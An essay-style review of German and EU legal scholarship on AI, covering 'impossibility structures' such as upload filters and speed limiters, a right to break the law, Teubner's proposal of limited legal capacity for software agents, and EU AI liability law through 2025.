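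By contrast, the EU principle of full effectiveness, on which Rademacher cites his doctoral supervisor Schmidt-Aßmann, requires national authorities to apply EU law so that it achieves its purpose. If a filter could prevent nearly every copyright infringement, an authority that preferred occasional enforcement would seem to breach this principle. But the principle has never required authorities to prevent every violation, and the 2022 ruling on upload filters shows that fundamental rights limit the means of enforcement.

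### Victims, equal enforcement and two rival proposals

Anyone who argues that people should remain able to break the law has to justify this to those who are hurt as a result. Fining a speeding driver doesn't help a pedestrian the driver has already killed. Rich adds that prevention spares offenders and their families the consequences of prison, and spares innocent people unnecessary police stops. The German constitution also obliges the state to protect life, although legislators have wide discretion over how to do so.

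Rich proposes weighing the benefits and drawbacks of each structure separately. Rademacher objects that this amounts to a case-by-case assessment, with chilling and scattering effects on one side and the state's duty to protect potential victims on the other. If he is right that better AI reduces these effects, the balance will increasingly favor prevention. But his summary leaves out autonomy, bodily integrity and the educational function of criminal justice, which Rich also considers, and more accurate AI does not make these less important.

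Rademacher's emphasis on dangerous activities gives some independent weight to victims' interests, because the state can intervene most easily where lives are at risk. It does less for victims of non-physical harm. Someone whose intimate pictures are uploaded without consent has a strong interest in an upload filter, even though uploading is not normally dangerous.

The other serious objection concerns equal enforcement. Police officers choose whom to stop and prosecutors choose whom to charge, and prejudice can influence both. Impossibility structures remove these choices. In 2004 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a tax on speculative gains from securities because the authorities had so few means of checking compliance that, in effect, only honest taxpayers paid it. A right that preserves gaps in enforcement could preserve this kind of unfairness. But impossibility structures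 can be unequal too. If only new cars have speed limiters, people with older cars will be able to speed for years.

Woodrow Hartzog and three co-authors proposed a different safeguard in 2015. They argued that inefficiency in law enforcement has value because many laws assume some leniency. They wanted to preserve that inefficiency by keeping a human in the loop who can consider the context and let a trivial violation go. Rademacher compares the idea to Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts fully automated decisions, and thinks it can hardly be effective in the arbitrary form Hartzog and his co-authors propose. It is also difficult to apply to his examples. An employee can review a blocked video the next day, but nobody can review a car's automatic speed restriction while the driver is trying to overtake.

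### Later responses

The German discussion continued after the 2019 article. Franz Hofmann (2020) took up the question of a right to do wrong in *Standpunkt*, a one-page opinion piece in the *Neue Juristische Wochenschrift*.

Custers, a Dutch scholar of law and technology, cites Rademacher's 2019 article and his 2020 chapter on law enforcement. Custers shares the worry about perfect enforcement but calls a right to break the law an "oxymoron", because rules are pointless if people can choose which ones to follow. He is concerned about how legal systems develop. Many Western countries stopped enforcing their blasphemy laws long before they repealed them. If technology had enforced them perfectly, he suggests, legislators might have missed the signs that the laws were outdated.

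Custers would therefore give officials discretion instead of giving citizens a right. Police officers could depart from a rule if they explained why, and society would decide which rules require unconditional compliance, much like the democratic decision Rademacher recommends in his 2020 chapter. Custers's proposal avoids the awkward idea of a right to do what the law forbids. Unlike Rademacher's, however, it doesn't help when an impossibility structure prevents people from breaking a rule, because discretion only helps if someone has already broken the rule or is able to.

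Thomas (2024) argues that the state has a duty not to enforce its own law in some circumstances, even where the laws are just and fairly applied. Other considerations can override this duty, but it at least rules out maximal enforcement. A legislature could respect it without recognizing a right to offend, which answers Custers's objection. But if no individual holds a corresponding right, it is unclear who could go to court when the state ignores the duty.

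Günther, a legal theorist in Frankfurt, also denies that there is a right to deviate from the law, but he thinks it matters that people are able to. We hold each other responsible because we assume that everyone can understand a rule, decide whether to follow it and give reasons for the decision. He fears that if machines take over compliance, people will lose practice in moral judgment, including the judgment they need to criticize bad laws. He admits that it would be hard to argue publicly against a chip that prevents speeding or drunk driving. He sees the problem as one of degree, arising when such devices replace responsibility across many areas of life. It is hard to base a legal limit on such a cumulative problem because courts usually review one measure at a time.

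## Who answers for what an AI system does

Günther's worry about devices that replace human responsibility also appears in Rademacher's 2020 essay "Künstliche Intelligenz und neue Verantwortungsarchitektur" (artificial intelligence and a new architecture of responsibility), in the collection edited by Eifert. Most of the essay concerns the more immediate problem of who answers for the harm an AI system causes. Rademacher speaks of an architecture because he is interested in how bans, rules, authorities, liability and punishment work together. He considers it largely hopeless to design the whole structure in one essay, so he lists its parts and asks where AI might force lawyers to think differently about responsibility.

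### Four features of digital agents

Rademacher uses the term "digital agents" for software that can change the virtual or physical world. He thinks lawyers broadly agree on four features that make these agents hard to regulate. They are increasingly widespread and work across borders. They are unpredictable, and often nobody can explain a particular action. They are networked with other software and with people, so they may act on information that the person dealing with them doesn't have and can hardly trace afterwards. And they depend on past data and apply its patterns to their users.

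A loan application could involve all four. A bank in Hanover might buy credit scores from a foreign company whose software combines data from phone providers and online shops. The applicant doesn't know about this data, the bank clerk can't explain the score, and the score may be low because earlier borrowers from the same district defaulted.

In the abstract, none of this is new to lawyers. Companies, animals and other people are black boxes too. Environmental and chemicals law deals with risky technologies, courts regularly handle damage whose cause is unclear, and European administrative law covers authorities that share information. Rademacher therefore agrees with Wischmeyer that distributing responsibility for AI is difficult but requires no entirely new structures. The law mostly has to combine familiar parts in new ways.

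### Five building blocks

The most drastic of these parts is a ban. Rademacher thinks lawyers seldom mention bans because people reflexively see them as hostile to progress. Legislators rarely prohibit a whole technology, but they often prohibit particular uses of one, as they have with genetic test results. They can also impose a moratorium, which the European Commission briefly considered for facial recognition.

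Where AI is allowed, substantive rules must govern how people train and use it. These can be statutes or duties of care in contract and tort law, for example a duty to test a medical system on patients like those it will later assess. In 2020 Rademacher thought legislators, authorities, courts and standards bodies all still had to develop such rules. Like Hoffmann-Riem, he rejects relying mainly on self-regulation, because IT companies have too much power over the people affected.

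Institutions and procedures are needed to check whether anyone follows the rules. Rademacher's example is a draft treaty between the German states that gave their media authorities extensive rights to demand information from platforms. He adds that such rights are not enough if officials only start learning about a technology after something has gone wrong, since private parties hold much of the knowledge. He cites a Federal Constitutional Court decision on environmental law, which held that legislators may not leave gaps in scientific knowledge to private experts indefinitely. He also treats the question of whether people must always be told that they are dealing with software as part of this topic.

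Liability law determines who pays. Courts can reverse the burden of proof or presume causation, and legislators can make an operator liable without fault, often together with compulsory insurance. Rademacher particularly likes a proposal by the private-law scholar Herbert Zech for an AI insurance scheme modeled on Germany's statutory workplace accident insurance. Accident insurers pay compensation and also collect knowledge about how accidents happen, which Rademacher thinks would be just as useful for AI.

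The last block is sanctions, for which Rademacher uses the English word "blamability". He explains it casually as still having someone to shout at. In law this mostly means offenses of negligence. An engineer who releases driving software despite failed braking tests could be guilty of negligent homicide if a pedestrian dies. When many people and systems contribute to a mistake, prosecutors can draw on existing principles for dividing responsibility within a team, such as surgeons and nurses.

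### A criminal offense that may be too vague

Rademacher also points to an offense requiring intent that specialists in AI and criminal law had largely overlooked. It arises from two data protection provisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions are broad, but they generally require "suitable measures" to protect the person's rights. Section 42 of the German Data Protection Act, as Rademacher quotes it, sets a penalty of up to two years in prison for anyone who processes non-public personal data without authorization, either for payment or with the intent to enrich themselves or harm someone.

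Together, the two provisions could make it a crime to run an automated decision system without adequate safeguards. Rademacher sees this as backing many of his other building blocks with criminal penalties, but he doubts that the combination is constitutional. The Basic Law requires criminal statutes to be definite enough that people know in advance what is punishable. He considers Article 22 extremely vague, and a manager can hardly tell from it which safeguards a court will later find suitable.

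The word "solely" poses a similar problem. In 2023 the European Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The ruling settled a long-standing dispute, but "strongly" is also an imprecise test for imposing a prison sentence. Rademacher's doubt is therefore still convincing, although the offense may rarely matter in practice because prosecution requires a formal complaint.

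### Why AI may have to meet higher standards

Rademacher thinks there are good reasons to demand more from AI than from people, at least in some areas. One is scale, a point he also makes about police facial recognition. The other is that people forgive human mistakes more readily than a machine's. Here he draws on the sociologist Armin Nassehi, who expects humans to keep the privilege of being allowed to make mistakes.

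Scale is a better reason for stricter standards than how readily people forgive errors. Forgiveness is a reaction, and turning it into a legal standard can do harm. Suppose doctors miss 10 of 100 tumors and a diagnostic system misses 7. If a regulator only admits systems that miss 5 or fewer, three more patients go undiagnosed than if the system were used. Stricter standards make more sense for errors that a system repeats everywhere, or that always affect the same group.

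### Teubner's case for responsible software

In the second half of the essay, Rademacher discusses three questions that he calls "disruptive" and on which lawyers disagree. The first is whether a machine can itself be responsible.

Gunther Teubner, a scholar of private law and legal sociology in Frankfurt, thinks it can. *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?* (Teubner 2019) summarizes a long article from the year before. He starts from the premise that people lose control over self-learning software agents because nobody, including the programmer, can fully predict what they will decide. His next premise is that liability under existing law depends on human misconduct. An operator who can show that they did nothing wrong therefore owes nothing, and the customer bears the loss. This gap will grow as companies delegate more tasks to these agents.

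Teubner then has to show that software can act at all. He regards a company as a chain of communications, not a group of people, and says society attributes actions to that chain. Software agents are flows of information, and he argues that society can attribute actions to them in the same way, without claiming that they have minds.

Rademacher's legal threshold for autonomy is decision under uncertainty. An agent meets it if it has to choose between alternatives, must optimize several criteria in doing so, and behaves in ways its programmer can correct but can't predict or explain afterwards. A thermostat doesn't meet this threshold, but a trading system that weighs risk against return may.

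Most lawyers who see a gap in liability want to close it with strict liability, which makes the operator of a dangerous thing pay even without fault. Teubner objects that it was made for things that malfunction, like a bursting boiler, whereas the danger here is a wrong decision. Strict liability also usually excludes purely financial losses. He prefers to treat the software agent like an employee. Under section 278 of the German Civil Code, a company that uses a person to perform a contract is liable for that person's breaches, and Teubner sees no reason why it should escape liability by using software for the same job.

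He thinks only a legal subject can be an assistant in this sense, so he concludes that software agents need limited legal capacity, though not full legal personhood. They could make contracts on someone's behalf, and the operator would be liable for their wrongful decisions.

### Rademacher's response

Rademacher finds the proposal tempting because, if digital agents really were like companies, lawyers would have a model for the whole legal framework. But in Eifert he objects that Teubner defines responsibility broadly and then deals only with contracts and compensation, leaving out public law and criminal law, and so gives no overall account of responsibility. In his view, comparisons with companies, animals or nuclear power are useful as a source of individual rules but dangerous as models for a whole framework, because readers remember that an agent "must take responsibility like a company"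 and forget that this only meant paying damages.

Rademacher accepts that software could fill several of the building blocks. Legislators could attach a pool of money to an agent, engineers are working on systems that explain their decisions, and supervisors will need algorithms to test other algorithms. Software might eventually draft rules where the law only has to optimize something and no value judgment is involved.

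Blame can't be transferred to software. The condemnation in a criminal sentence has no effect on a machine, so punishing it achieves nothing. The philosopher Luciano Floridi accepts that lawyers may therefore sometimes have to stop looking for a responsible individual, but Rademacher considers it indispensable that someone can be blamed. To blame someone, however, a court has to break a decision down into the contributions of individuals, and if it finds only digital agents, the gap that Teubner wanted to close reopens.

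This shows that Teubner's proposal is incomplete as an overall framework, but it doesn't refute the proposal as private law, which is all Teubner claims for it. It is also not obvious that someone must be to blame for every serious accident, since criminal law already accepts that people can die even when everyone involved took proper care. Rademacher's point is stronger as a warning about how companies organize their systems. They should not be able to arrange them so that no human contribution can ever be identified.

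The legal theorist Marietta Auer criticizes Teubner's reasoning more directly, and Rademacher cites one of her objections with approval. In *Rechtsfähige Softwareagenten* (2019), she argues that even if software is a communicating system, that does not determine its legal status. A manufacturer is liable for defective products whatever its legal form, and nobody creates a new legal person for that purpose. She also denies that every uncompensated loss is a gap in the law, because the law normally leaves accidental losses where they fall. She doubts that a digital agent would respond to the threat of liability, and would instead program it to avoid the unwanted conduct.

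That last objection doesn't account for part of the proposal, since Teubner wants the operator to pay, and operators respond to costs. But the objection about status is hard to answer. A legislature could make operators liable for their software as they are for their staff, and get Teubner's result without making the software a legal subject.

Teubner has since developed his proposal with Anna Beckers. In *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct* (2023), they propose three liability regimes, rejecting both a uniform "e-person" and separate rules for every device. For a single agent, the operator would be liable as a principal. Their example is a Hong Kong investor who lost over $20 million in one day through a trading computer. Where people and software work together so closely that nobody can separate their contributions, as in a journalistic investigation, the law would treat them as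 a joint enterprise. Where many algorithms reinforce each other, as in the American stock market crash of May 2010, an industry fund would pay. These regimes distinguish more cases than the company analogy Rademacher criticized, but they still cover only liability.

### Do citizens have to supply data?

Rademacher's second disruptive question concerns a responsibility of citizens. Since 2018, Finland has required transport companies to share data with each other so that travelers can combine buses, trains and taxis more easily. In its 2020 white paper on AI, the European Commission warned that a flaw in an autonomous car's object recognition might cause an accident, and that poor or missing data can create such risks. Rademacher draws a conclusion the Commission did not state, that anyone who withholds their data may be endangering lives.

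He largely accepts this new duty, because good AI is impossible without personal data. He thinks the transparent citizen can no longer be prevented, and he worries more about a citizen optimized for the common good. He therefore proposes that data sharing must not have consequences that steer people's behavior, and that the state should not link it to incentives. Under this rule, a health authority could use people's exercise records to study heart disease, but could not reward those who exercise more.

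The line is clear in principle, but Rademacher admits it will be extremely hard to maintain when the aim is as urgent as stopping climate change. The coronavirus pandemic tested the idea while he was finishing the essay. In March 2020 the German government withdrew a draft that would have let health authorities use phone data to trace contacts. Rademacher did not want an emergency to set the general standard, but he asked whether hypothetical abuse by a democratic state should outweigh concrete burdens such as lockdowns. This question fits his earlier skepticism about abstract fears of misuse, but it is harder to reconcile with his own rule, which also guards against a step the state has not yet taken.

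### Can AI relieve people of too much?

For the third question, Rademacher assumes that the technical problems have been solved, so that AI works reliably, people can understand it, and it is clear which human has to step in when something goes wrong. He doubts that the architecture would be complete even then. He sees the purpose of AI as relieving people of the burden of deciding, and too much relief could leave them unable to take responsibility.

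He has three concerns. People may lose skills they still need, such as making a diagnosis without a computer. They may get stuck on paths set by their own past behavior when software chooses their news, partners or degree courses. And they may stop seeing themselves as the ones who govern if impossibility structures surround them. He notes the irony that data protection law, meant to secure autonomy, promotes such structures by requiring privacy by design.

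In this part of the essay, Rademacher also suggests that democracy might justify the practical ability to break the law better than legal freedom does, since legal freedom exists only within the law's limits. His reason is that being able to disobey lets citizens take part in deciding whether a rule is right. He had explored this in a 2019 lecture in Berlin on the legal value of chance in an AI society.

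Rademacher's remedy is "disruptive law" in a narrow sense: rules that deliberately keep some chance and friction in the system. One proposal he discusses is to have diagnostic software occasionally show doctors a false diagnosis, then reveal the error before anyone acts on it. Doctors who expect such tests have a reason to keep checking. Another option is to have humans and machines compete at the same task where this would not reduce efficiency.

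The medical proposal is plausible because one can measure whether doctors become more attentive, and stop if they just become distrustful. It is much less clear how a legislature would set the right amount of chance in dating apps or law enforcement, and Rademacher leaves this open. He concludes by urging legal scholars to plan for AI that works. He thinks they probably won't need machine responsibility, expects that citizens and companies will have to supply data, and wants some measures that keep people using their own abilities.

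### The academy's 2021 report

Rademacher continued this work in an interdisciplinary group at the Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences. The group's final report, *Verantwortungsvoller Einsatz von KI?* (Ammon, Dössel and colleagues, 2021), combines joint recommendations with sections for which only their named authors are responsible.

In his own section, Rademacher complains that the legal debate has moved so far ahead of the technology that it is hard to follow. He finds agreement that regulation should depend on the sector and the risk, because it matters whether software selects advertisements, cuts off someone's electricity or fires a cruise missile. He now lists five features instead of four, because he separates links between systems from links between systems and people. An automated score may influence a bank clerk who formally decides on a loan so strongly that it is doubtful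 how much the clerk can still decide, and Rademacher adds that the clerk may not even want to.

He does not address whether machines can be responsible, but sees few objections to making assets attached to an AI system liable in private law. In criminal law, he doubts that switching off a machine is comparable to punishing a person. He also returns to Zech's insurance, which would pay after any "AI accident" without anyone having to establish who contributed what. Olaf Dössel, a biomedical engineer, argues in his section that if no human could have prevented the damage, nobody is responsible for it. This is compatible with such insurance, because an insurer can pay even when nobody is to blame.

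The joint recommendations are about human competence. The group wants developers to design systems whose results people can understand, and legislators to regulate, sector by sector, those that don't meet this standard. It also calls for professional training and for education about AI from school onward. It notes that not using AI can be irresponsible where AI performs better than people. According to the foreword, all members agreed that responsibility ultimately presupposes a rational subject, and that debating whether AI itself can be responsible is a dead end. This is closer to Rademacher's position than to Teubner's, though it doesn't rule out a fund or insurance that only pays compensation.

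### EU liability law since the essay

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have kept liability for fault but made fault easier to prove. It would have let courts order AI providers to hand over evidence and, under certain conditions, presume causation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would probably drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) analyzes this failure. The formal notice of withdrawal appeared on October 6, 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

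Some governments had doubted that they needed the directive because the EU was also extending its product liability rules to software. The new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It makes manufacturers of defective software, including AI, liable even if they were not at fault. Courts can order them to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect where the technology makes one excessively difficult to prove. This largely confirms Rademacher's expectation that lawmakers would recombine familiar tools, and it gives software no legal status of its own.

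But the directive covers death, injury, property damage and data loss, not purely financial losses, so the Hong Kong investor could not rely on it. Someone in his position still depends on national contract and tort law, where Teubner found the gap.
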